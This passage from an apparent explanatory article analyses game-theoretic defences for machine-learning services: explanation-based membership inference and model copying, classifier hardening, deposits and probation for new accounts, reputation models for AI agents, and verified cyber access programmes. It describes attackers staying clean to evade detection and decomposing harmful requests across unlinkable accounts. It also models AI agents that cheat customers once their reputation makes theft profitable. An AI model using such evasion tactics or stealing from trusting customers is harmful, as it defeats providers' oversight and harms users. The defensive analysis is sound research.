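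They also chose different payoffs for each method. With Gradient*Input, the attacker lost 4.62 units by dropping the disguise and gained 30 from a successful attack, a ratio of about 0.15. For the other methods, the ratio was between 0.65 and 2.56. The attacker may have succeeded because the loss was small relative to the gain, regardless of the explanation method. This version also did not test whether anyone could identify training records.

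The 2024 version did test this, using five standard datasets:

| Dataset | Contents | Records | Features | Did the curves converge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Shopping histories | 197,324 | 600 | Yes |
| Texas | Hospital discharges | 67,330 | 6,170 | Yes |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs | 60,000 | 3,072 | No |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs | 60,000 | 3,072 | Yes |
| Adult | US census records | 5,000 sampled from 48,842 | 104 | Yes |

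Kumari and colleagues trained a network on each dataset and generated explanations with four methods. Gradient*Input multiplies each feature's value by the output's sensitivity to it. Integrated Gradients adds up that sensitivity along a path from a blank input to the real one. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the prediction's score back through the network one layer at a time, and Guided Backpropagation keeps only positive influences. The researchers then simulated 100 stages of the game and counted how many training records had a variance below the system's cut-off.

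With Gradient*Input, this identified more than half the training records in every dataset except CIFAR-10. With the other three methods, it identified every training record in Purchase and Texas but fewer than half in CIFAR-10. Of those three, only layer-wise relevance propagation identified more than half in Adult. Kumari and colleagues attribute the CIFAR-10 result to large fluctuations in the variance.

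These percentages cover only records that were in the training data. A rule that called every record a member would score 100%, so the perfect results could just mean that the cut-off was very high. Suppose 1% of the records an attacker cares about are members, and its rule flags all of them and half of the rest. Fewer than 2% of the flagged records would then be members. *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (2024) sets a more useful standard: whether an attacker can confidently identify particular members while wrongly flagging few non-members.

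The experiment also favors the attacker, because it applies the system's own cut-off to explanations without added noise. The sequence of queries was simulated, with drift and volatility taken from the explanations of test records. The printed formula for the simulation omits the factor of time that multiplies the drift, so a simulation that followed it exactly would produce a variance that spread out over time but had no upward trend.

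#### Changing the data and the model

Further tests used artificial data with 10, 100, 1,000 or 6,000 features and two or 100 classes. A small network with two hidden layers could not learn to separate 100 classes. Its loss, a measure of prediction error, was about 5.74, which is worse than the roughly 4.6 that guessing all 100 classes with equal probability would give on the usual scale. In that case π stayed at 1 and the system added no noise.

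For a larger network with two classes, the game did not work at 10 features because the simulated variance fell to zero. The attack identified more than half the training records at 1,000 features but fewer than half at 100 and at 6,000. With 100 classes, the larger network produced no equilibrium. In these results, the risk did not steadily rise or fall with the number of features.

Kumari and colleagues also trained the Purchase, Texas and Adult models for 30, 50 and 60 passes through the data. Longer training can lead to *overfitting*, in which a model learns details of its training records that don't apply elsewhere. The share of training records identified rose for Adult, stayed the same for Texas and fell for Purchase, so they conclude that overfitting does not necessarily help the attacker. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review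 of the field, names overfitting as a main cause of membership inference. The experiment did not count false accusations, so it is weak evidence against that view.

### Who knows what in the explanation game

The game has one user, so an attacker can't divide its queries among several accounts. Both sides also know the drift, the volatility and every payoff, whereas a real provider would have to guess what the attacker gains. Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, study a defender who does not know the attacker's objective. They show that threshold rules with only a few parameters can describe the equilibria, and give a method for learning good rules from experience. Their approach could help with unknown payoffs, but they study a classification game and do not address when an attacker should stop waiting.

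A more basic problem is that the provider may never detect the attack. When the system detects an attack, its probability π drops to zero and the attacker incurs a penalty. In membership inference, however, the attacker can do the last step, comparing a number with a cut-off, on its own computer. It needs only an explanation for the record in question from the service, and that request can look like any other. The provider might then have no reason to close the account.

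### Choosing how much protection to use

In *Playing to Learn Better*, Dasgupta, Collins and McCarrick (2020) consider a service that answers every query but can choose which classifier to use. Some queries are clean, and others are adversarial examples. The provider can *harden* a classifier by training it on altered examples, but this costs money and may be unnecessary for clean queries. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore keep several classifiers, hardened to different degrees, and choose among them.

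The adversary's type in this game is the strength of the alteration in its current query. It can change from one round to the next, unlike the permanent honest or malicious type in the explanation game. The service (the "learner") does not observe it, so it keeps a probability for each strength. Its expected payoff from a classifier is

chance of a correct prediction × value of a correct prediction − cost of the classifier

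averaged over the possible strengths. The adversary's payoff is the chance of a wrong prediction multiplied by its value to the adversary, minus the cost of making the alteration.

#### The algorithm

The learner prepares through self-play against a simulated adversary:

1. The learner chooses a classifier, or a set of probabilities for choosing among them.
2. The simulated adversary sees that choice, picks an alteration strength and sends ten queries.
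3. Both sides receive their payoffs, and play continues to a depth of 20 moves.
4. The algorithm passes the payoffs back up the tree of possible moves, so that the learner can see which early choices led to good results.
5. The learner updates its probabilities for the different strengths and starts again, for ten trials in all.

Searching every branch of the tree would take too long, so the algorithm uses Monte Carlo tree search, which samples only some of them. Dasgupta and colleagues compare two ways of choosing the next move. The first picks each side's best reply to its opponent. The second, called the upper confidence bound, adds a bonus for moves the search has rarely tried.

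They also compare two methods of updating the probabilities, Bayes' rule and *fictitious play*, the latter of which counts how often each strength has followed each classifier. With either method, the learner's estimate came within about 5% of the true distribution after roughly six trials. But the simulated adversary drew its moves from that distribution. A real provider would have to estimate the distribution from live traffic, where it often can't tell which queries someone has altered.

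### Results on Yelp reviews

Dasgupta and colleagues tested the method on Yelp reviews, which the classifiers had to label as positive or negative. An alteration of strength 1 replaces the character that most influences the prediction, and strengths 2 and 3 replace two and three characters. All three classifiers were copies of one neural network that reads text character by character. L0 learned only from unaltered reviews. L1 and L2 had extra training on 200,000 reviews altered at strength 1 and strength 2 respectively.

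| Queries | L0 alone | L1 alone | L2 alone | Game's choice | How often the game used L0 / L1 / L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.9% | 94.3% | 94.0% | 93.2% | 44% / 29% / 27% |
| Strength 1 | 86.8% | 88.0% | 87.8% | 87.2% | 40% / 24% / 36% |
| Strength 2 | 77.1% | 79.2% | 81.5% | 80.6% | 24% / 25% / 51% |
| Strength 3 | 68.1% | 70.6% | 75.0% | 72.2% | 40% / 20% / 40% |

The middle columns show the percentage of predictions that were correct. The game's figures use the upper-confidence-bound method, and 98% of the queries in each row were of the type named.

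The game used the strongest classifier most when the queries had strength 2, as it should. But for strength 1 it used L0 most often, although L1 was more accurate, and for strength 3 it used L0 as often as L2, although L2 was right nearly seven percentage points more often. Dasgupta and colleagues say this happened because none of the classifiers had trained on strength 3, but that does not explain why the method failed to favour the best one.

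They report that the game's choices earned the learner a higher payoff than always using L2, because the weaker classifiers cost less, but they don't give the costs. If L0 is free and L1 costs half as much per query as L2, the game's mixture beats L2 only when L2's cost per query exceeds a minimum share of the value of a correct prediction. That share is about 1.4% on clean queries, 2.5% at strength 2 and 5.6% at strength 3. On clean queries, always using L0 would have cost less than the mixture and been more accurate.

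The accuracy figures are still useful for choosing a level of protection. L1 is slightly more accurate than L2 on clean reviews and clearly less accurate on reviews altered at strength 2. If those are the only two kinds of query, L2 is more accurate overall once about 10% of queries are altered. If L2 also costs half a cent more per query and a correct answer is worth $1, L2 is worth the extra cost only when more than about 30% are altered. This is the same kind of threshold as in the one-request rule, with a stronger classifier in place of a check.

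### How the two games treat cost and timing

| | Explanation game | Classifier game |
|---|---|---|
| What the defender chooses | How much noise to add and when to block | Which classifier answers |
| Cost of defending | Detection cost and less informative explanations | A cost for each classifier |
| Loss to honest users | Noise, but nothing for a false block | A small difference in accuracy |
| Attacker's timing | A single decision to stop and attack | No waiting, and a new alteration strength each round |
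| After an attack | The account is worthless | Play continues |

The classifier game accounts for cost more clearly, but its attacker has no reputation to lose. The game is repeated mostly in the learner's simulation, so it does not show how a customer's behavior one month affects its treatment the next. Dasgupta and colleagues acknowledge that a real adversary might act slowly to mislead the learner, but leave this for later work. An earlier position paper by Dasgupta and Collins, *Towards a Repeated Bayesian Stackelberg Game Model for Robustness Against Adversarial Learning*, proposed a game in which the learner commits first.

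An attacker could exploit the classifier game by sending clean queries until the learner switched to L0, then sending one of strength 3. That query would succeed 32% of the time, compared with 25% against L2. If a success is worth $1,000, the mimicry gains the attacker only about $70. The gain is small because the learner keeps some protection in place even for users it trusts.

### Later work on explanation attacks

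There appears to be no published test of either game on a current commercial service, but research on the attacks has continued. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies in which attackers use explanations to copy a model, identify its training records or reconstruct private data. Several of its findings show limits on what any policy based on a customer's query history can achieve.

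An attacker may need very few queries. With a linear model, the simplest kind, an attacker can recover all the weights from a single explanation that shows how sensitive the output is to each input. In one experiment with images of handwritten digits, ten such explanations were enough to make a copy with 95% accuracy, while an attacker who received only labels needed 1,000 queries. An attacker who can finish in ten queries has little reason to build up a record of honest use first.

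Some attacks also work after the provider switches explanations off, because the attacker can construct its own from the predictions. Others use leaked explanations that the service produced for somebody else, and blocking a suspicious customer does not prevent those attacks. Oksuz and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how much better the same attacker does with explanations than without them. The 2024 game experiments did not make that comparison.

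Membership inference no longer depends on a single cut-off for all records either. *DeepLeak* (2026) describes a method in which the attacker trains hundreds of imitation models and judges each record separately. The attacker trains them on its own computers, where the provider can't observe it.

*Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* and *Explanations Leak* (2026) both study *differential privacy* as a defence. This technique adds carefully measured noise during training so that no single record has much influence on the finished model. The provider does not have to guess who is malicious, so an attacker gains nothing from a clean history. However, the noise can make both the predictions and the explanations less useful for every user.

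## Fresh accounts, linked accounts and verified users

Closing an account deters an attacker only if the account is hard to replace. In the running example, checking 25% of requests deters an attacker who would lose $4,000 of standing. If the attacker can open an equally good account for free, they lose no standing, and the same formula gives an impossible checking rate of 125%, so checks can't deter them.

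Even if the provider checks every request, the account must be worth at least the $250 worked out earlier. The attacker loses four accounts on average for each successful strike, so at $250 each, the losses equal the $1,000 that the strike earns.

Attackers who return under new accounts also make honest newcomers look more suspicious. If each of 200 malicious users opens ten accounts while 9,800 honest users open one each, 17% of accounts are malicious instead of 2%. Even 2% is a problem if malicious users attack on their first request. In that case, refusing every newcomer's first request would cost the provider about $4.90 per account, while checking it would cost about $41, mostly because of missed attacks. Checking is cheaper only if turning away an honest newcomer costs the provider more than about $43.

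### Newcomers who pay their dues

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied how much people cooperate when they can change their names freely. In each round of their game, players meet in random pairs, and each either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, they get 1 unit each. If one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. If both cheat, they get nothing. Every round, some players leave for good and the same number of new players join. Everyone can see what a player has done under their current name, but can't tell whether a new name belongs to a new player or an existing one.

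If names are permanent, players can trust every newcomer and punish anyone who cheated in the previous round. If name changes are free, a cheater can return as a newcomer and be trusted again. Players could in theory deter cheating by never cooperating with anyone again after a single offence, but in practice one typing mistake or one person who enjoys causing trouble would end cooperation for everybody.

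A more robust convention is for established players to cheat newcomers some of the time, and for newcomers to put up with it. Friedman and Resnick call this paying dues. A player who changes names has to go through it again. If a tenth of the players leave each round, established players need to cheat the newcomers they meet about 58% of the time. A newcomer's average payoff in the first round is then slightly negative, compared with about 1.06 units for an established player. Honest newcomers later collect dues from others, which makes up for about half of what they lost.

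If a share α of players leaves each round, the average payoff, as a share of what full cooperation would give, is

1 − α/(2 − α)

The loss is about 0.5% when players stay for 100 rounds on average, 5% when they stay for ten, and 11% when they stay for five. The loss from distrusting newcomers is therefore largest in services that people use briefly.

Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does noticeably better in a large population where people sometimes make mistakes. Established players must expect to earn enough more than newcomers to make starting over unattractive. The most efficient way to create that gap is to transfer value from newcomers to established players. A slow start at low stakes is less efficient because newcomers lose value that nobody else receives. Staged access has the same drawback, but it also limits the damage from attackers who can't be deterred.

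Online markets had already developed similar customs. On eBay, a seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear but send goods to an established buyer straight away. When people traded game cards, the trader without a record had to send their card first and hope the other would send one back.

### Fees, deposits and probation

An entry fee turns these dues into an explicit price, but the same fee matters much more to some people than to others. Suppose again that a tenth of players leave each round, so an ordinary player expects to stay for ten rounds and gain at most about 10 units. With Friedman and Resnick's payoffs, a fee of about 1.1 units stops ordinary players from cheating and returning. Deterring a rich player who cares only a hundredth as much about money would take a fee of 111 units, which no ordinary player would pay. A fee that ordinary players can afford therefore won't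 deter rich players or well-funded attackers.

In the running example, the fee would have to be $250 if the provider checked every request, or $4,000 if it checked a quarter of them. In the earlier pricing example, an honest customer paid $2 for an answer worth $3, a gain of $1. At that rate, the customer would need 250 answers to recover a $250 fee, so people with only a few questions would stay away.

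A deposit is easier on honest customers than a fee because they get it back when they leave. The provider keeps it only after catching an attack. Friedman and Resnick note that deposits, unlike fees, require a central authority to decide who has misbehaved. An access provider already makes that decision when it closes accounts.

The table shows the deposit needed at several checking rates. It assumes that the deposit costs its owner 5% a year in lost interest.

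| Share of requests checked | Deposit that deters a strike | Lost interest per year | Checks and false blocks for 100 requests a year | For 1,000 requests a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $250 | $12.50 | $110 | $1,100 |
| 50% | $1,500 | $75 | $55 | $550 |
| 25% | $4,000 | $200 | $27.50 | $275 |
| 10% | $11,500 | $575 | $11 | $110 |

For a customer who sends 100 requests a year, the cheapest of these arrangements overall is a small deposit with every request checked. For one who sends 1,000, it is a $4,000 deposit with 25% of requests checked. But the provider pays for the checks and the customer loses the interest on the deposit, so the provider may prefer a larger deposit than the one that minimizes their combined cost. Many honest customers also can't spare $4,000, even if they will eventually get it back.

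The provider must investigate alarms before keeping anyone's deposit. If each false alarm cost the customer a $4,000 deposit, honest customers would lose an average of $20 per request at a 25% checking rate.

Probation makes newcomers wait or limits their service. Suppose a new customer's first 125 requests cost $2 each and can't reach anything worth stealing. An attacker with no use for the answers spends $250 to get an account through probation. An honest customer still gains $1 from each answer if the limited service is useful enough.

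A waiting period without such a charge is much weaker, because an attacker can open 100 accounts on the same day, wait once for the period to end on all of them, and then use them one after another.

### AI agents that can start again

The same problem arises in markets where AI agents sell services to people and to one another, and handle the payments themselves. ERC-8004, a standard proposed in August 2025 for the Ethereum blockchain, gives each agent a public identity and a record of customer feedback. It doesn't tie that identity to a verified person or company, so whoever controls the agent may be able to abandon the identity and register a new one.

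*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models when an agent in such a market stays honest. The agent's reputation, which consists of a score and the amount of evidence behind it, determines how much business it handles in each period. An honest agent earns a fee *f* on each unit of business. A dishonest one takes a share θ of whatever it is handling, pays a cost to return, and starts again with very little business.

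A better reputation gives the agent more to lose, but it also gives it more to steal. If reputations change very slowly and nobody has to put up a deposit, the temptation to cheat grows with reputation when

θ > f/(1 − δ)

where δ is the discount factor. The right-hand side is the value today of earning the fee forever. In one of the paper's numerical settings, the fee is 6% and a cheat can take 70%. With δ at 0.9, the future fees are worth 60%, so a better reputation makes cheating more tempting. With δ at 0.95 they are worth 120%, and a better reputation makes the agent more careful.

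Suppose δ is 0.9 and returning costs 5% of the most business an agent can handle in one period. The formulas for slow-moving reputations then imply that the agent stays honest until its business reaches about 45% of that maximum, and steals once its business exceeds that level. Customers bring the agent more business because they trust its good record, and that business eventually makes stealing worthwhile.

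Gatta and colleagues also consider a *stake*, a deposit proportional to the business that the agent handles, which the agent loses if it cheats. The next table applies their formulas to the same agent, assuming that tying up money costs it 3% a period.

| Agent | Stake needed if returning costs 5% of maximum business | Stake needed if returning is free |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer with 1% of the maximum business | None | 66% of the business it handles |
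| Established agent with the maximum business | 8% | 21% |

When returning is free, a newcomer has no reputation to lose, so only a stake that removes almost all the profit from cheating will deter it. If returning is costly, the newcomer needs no stake, because it handles too little business to make one theft worthwhile. An 8% stake would cost an honest agent about 4% of its fee income, while a 66% stake would cost about a third.

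Stakes can also make honest service worse. Gatta and colleagues show that raising the stake never increases the effort of an agent that always stays honest, and may reduce it. Such an agent does good work now to earn profit from future business, and the cost of the stake reduces that profit.

They also compare letting an agent that cheats keep its old identity with a damaged reputation and making it start again. Keeping the identity generally makes cheating more attractive, because the agent's record retains some of its value. This suggests that closing an account deters misconduct more than lowering its trust score, as long as a new account starts in a worse position than the damaged one.

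The results come from theory and numerical solutions, without data from real agent markets. The model also follows one identity at a time, and Gatta and colleagues leave agents that run several identities to later work. An operator with many identities could use some to give the others good ratings, making the records less reliable.

### Counting the accounts that an attack uses up

A provider can also make an attack harder by forcing the attacker to use up more accounts. In *An Adversarial Strategic Game for Machine Learning as a Service*, Sun, Alpcan and colleagues (2023) built a small machine-learning service and tested a defence against attackers searching for adversarial examples. They counted how many of the attackers' accounts the defence banned.

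The detector is a neural network that Sun and colleagues trained to distinguish attackers from honest customers by the load each customer puts on the service. Its inputs are processor and memory use, operating system calls, user logs, and the size and timing of network packets. The earlier defence by Chen, Carlini and Wagner compared the queries themselves.

The decision to ban an account comes from a game with several stages:

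1. The attacker starts with a fixed number of accounts and chooses how each one behaves, using one of five attacking traffic patterns or an ordinary pattern.
2. The detector reports which accounts look malicious, with the error rates that Sun and colleagues measured on their test service.
3. The defender sees the reports but not the attacker's choices, and decides which accounts to ban.

The game ends when the attacker has no accounts left or the stages run out. Sun and colleagues approximated its equilibrium with an algorithm that plays many simulated games and gradually shifts towards the choices that would have done better. The defender follows the resulting strategy.

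They compared the method with the earlier query-comparison defence and two detectors designed for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a service with traffic. The traffic patterns came from records of such attacks. The table gives the number of attacking accounts banned in a fixed period.

| Traffic pattern | Query comparison | Better denial-of-service detector | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full strength | 754 | 1,635 | 1,633 |
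| Goldeneye | 203 | 1,138 | 1,361 |
| Rudy | 43 | 912 | 954 |
| Slowloris | 8 | 297 | 1,246 |
| Slowhttp | 12 | 299 | 958 |
| Total | 1,020 | 4,281 | 6,152 |

The sixfold increase that Sun and colleagues report comes from comparing the new method's total with that of query comparison. Over the better denial-of-service detector, the increase is only about 1.4-fold. The new method's main advantage is against attackers who use stealthier traffic. Its count falls by about 42% between its best and worst patterns, while query comparison almost stops working.

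The number of bans is an imperfect measure of how hard an attack is. Sun and colleagues treat it as the number of accounts the attacker needs, but it doesn't show how many accounts each successful attack used up. They also don't report how many honest accounts were banned by mistake, and a provider that banned everyone would do very well on this measure.

Forcing an attacker to use more accounts deters them only if accounts cost something. Suppose one success is worth $1,000 and requires the total number of accounts the table gives for each defense. At 50 cents an account, the attack would cost $510 against query comparison and $3,076 against the new method, so only the new method would make it unprofitable.

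### Linking accounts that belong together

A provider can try to link a returning attacker's new account to the old one, for example by comparing payment details, devices or the timing of requests. The attacker gets a clean record if the provider misses the link, and a false link can lead it to penalize an honest customer for somebody else's conduct.

Suppose a provider has 9,800 honest accounts and 200 accounts run by attackers who returned after a ban. It closes every account that it links to a banned one. If it links 80% of the attackers' accounts and 1% of the honest ones, it closes 160 malicious accounts and 98 honest ones, so about 38% of the closures are mistakes. People who share an office network or a family payment card would probably be affected most, so a link is better used as a reason to check an account than to close it.

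Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, show how much a defence that tracks requests depends on these links. They consider misuse in which no single answer is harmful but one person can combine several to cause harm. Histories help when honest users form persistent groups that the provider can recognize, because unfamiliar accounts then stand out. If honest and malicious requests both come from fresh accounts that look the same, the provider can't stop more attacks without refusing more honest requests.

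The cost of suspecting unfamiliar accounts depends on how many honest users have them. At the running example's $5 per false block, refusing every request from a fresh account costs an average of 5 cents per honest request if 1% of honest requests come from fresh accounts, and $5 if all of them do.

In the paper's experiments, none of the ten defences stopped the attacks while refusing less than 1% of honest requests for the same kind of help and less than 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Better analysis of the requests doesn't solve the problem, because the requests don't show who will receive and combine the answers. The paper's remedies are reliable links between identities, a cost for each fresh identity, and control over how people use the answers.

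A competitor might copy a model's outputs on a large scale to train its own model. Each request could pass for ordinary use, so this copying, too, is visible only in the total. Suppose the competitor wants a million answers and the provider limits each account to 1,000 a month. Finishing in a month takes 1,000 accounts, which cost $10,000 if a fresh account costs $10 and nothing if accounts are free. Halving the limit doubles the number of accounts needed but also restricts more honest customers. An exposure cap has the same weakness unless the provider can apply it to all the accounts one person controls.

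### Verified access to cybersecurity help

OpenAI combines several of these measures in Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for cybersecurity work. Its models usually block some cybersecurity requests, because the same answer can help one person repair a weakness and another exploit it. The programme reduces these refusals for users the company has verified. OpenAI announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (14 April 2026).

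The programme is now part of Daybreak, which OpenAI launched in May 2026. *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reported that the company added two levels of access on 10 August. Daybreak Blue offers general-purpose models for common defensive work. Daybreak Red gives approved organizations specialized models for more sensitive work, which can include authorized attacks on their own systems. OpenAI counts thousands of defenders across 2,000 approved organizations. These numbers measure take-up and are little evidence of how much misuse the programme prevents.

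By November 2026, OpenAI required individual applicants to have a paid plan, stronger sign-in settings and a physical security key, and to pass an identity check. The check included a government identity document and bank-style customer verification, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Biometric Update gave 1 September as the deadline for the security key, but OpenAI's later instructions gave existing members until 1 October.

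Organizations apply separately. In June 2026, OpenAI said it might ask them about their security work, the tasks they wanted to support and the workspace they would use. It weighed identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. The last criterion has little to do with honesty and probably favours large, established organizations.

Each condition makes a different form of abuse harder.

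| Condition | Abuse that it makes harder | Burden on honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Paid plan | Opening many accounts | A recurring charge |
| Identity check | Returning after a ban | Handing over personal documents |
| Physical security key | Taking over a verified account | Buying a key and keeping it safe |
| Ban on resale and access for outsiders | Using one approved account to serve many unapproved people | Separate workspaces for internal security work and customer products |

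The security key matters because a thief who takes over a verified account gets its privileges without passing the identity check. OpenAI accepts only keys whose secret credential can't be copied to another device. This may also make accounts harder to share, although a member could still give the key to someone else.

OpenAI's systems may still block or slow a verified member's request, or send it to a different model. Blue members face the standard safeguards on Astra, the company's flagship model, and only Red access reduces its refusals. A member who no longer meets the security requirements loses the extra access but keeps the ordinary ChatGPT account. This makes sense when the problem is a missing security key, but it would leave someone who has carried out an attack with an account to use.

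#### What verification tells the provider

Verification deters attackers by making a banned account hard to replace, but the cost of getting around verification limits this deterrent. If an attacker can rent someone else's verified account for $100, a ban costs the attacker at most $100 plus the value of any standing the account has built up. Without that standing, the loss is less than the $250 needed for deterrence even when the provider checks every request.

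Identity verification also gives the provider evidence before the account has any record. Suppose 95% of honest applicants and 10% of malicious ones pass. Starting from the running example's 10,000 users, the verified group contains 9,310 honest users and 20 malicious ones, so the provider's estimate of the probability that a user is malicious falls from 2% to about 0.2% after verification. Sending harmless requests can give a waiting attacker a clean record but doesn't help it pass an identity check.

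The group that fails verification contains 490 honest users and 180 malicious ones. A provider applying Bayes' rule would put the chance that a member is malicious at 27%. The honest users in this group now look much more likely to be malicious than they did before anyone was verified, though they have done nothing to deserve it.

### Privacy and exclusion

OpenAI refuses Daybreak access to anyone whose check shows they are under 18, and the programme isn't available in every region. OpenAI's support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind the result, so people without suitable documents may have no way to show that their work is legitimate. Criminals with good false documents may also pass verification.

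Mistakes can also affect users who have already passed verification. OpenAI disclosed that it had removed access from some individual Blue accounts while correcting a technical fault in its verification process. It apologized and asked those users to apply again under the current rules, but did not guarantee that they would regain access. Such an error could cost a researcher responding to an intrusion far more than the $5 for one refused request in the running example.

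OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* lets operators of critical infrastructure, nonprofits and maintainers of open-source software ask for help with the cost. After attacks on US water systems, the company also offered affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, along with access and technical assistance. Subsidies don't help people who can pay but live in an excluded region or can't pass the identity check.

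OpenAI applies a broader verification rule to organizations that want its latest models. Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* suggests that the company wants to keep out malicious developers, including those from particular countries, and tie each developer to a single organization. Tying developers to one organization brings the service closer to one identity per person, but screening by country can also exclude honest developers who live in those countries.

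Identity checks also let a company connect sensitive questions to a named person. *Online Masquerade* (Véliz, 2019) describes a similar conflict in online speech, where anonymity protects both people who face retaliation and wrongdoers, and proposes a redesign that relies on pseudonyms. Friedman and Resnick point out that people with a stigmatized illness may not join a support group if others can find out who they are.

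Friedman and Resnick propose a way for a service to limit each person to one account without learning who owns it. A trusted intermediary checks a person's real identity and certifies one pseudonym for each service. A cryptographic method called a *blind signature* lets the intermediary certify the pseudonym without seeing it. They compare the method to signing the outside of a sealed envelope that contains carbon paper, which copies the signature onto the letter inside. The service can then verify the signature to confirm that the user has no second certified account.

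If the service distrusts everyone without a certificate, a banned user has little to gain by returning under another name. Honest newcomers then don't have to pay dues or a large deposit. The intermediary might still guess who owns a pseudonym if the owner starts using it immediately after requesting it, so Friedman and Resnick suggest waiting a random time first.

Such a certificate would suit a service that only needs to make bans last. It wouldn't be enough for Daybreak, because OpenAI also wants to know whether applicants have permission to test the systems they ask about. An employer or the system's owner could vouch for that without naming the individual, but an independent researcher often has nobody who can.
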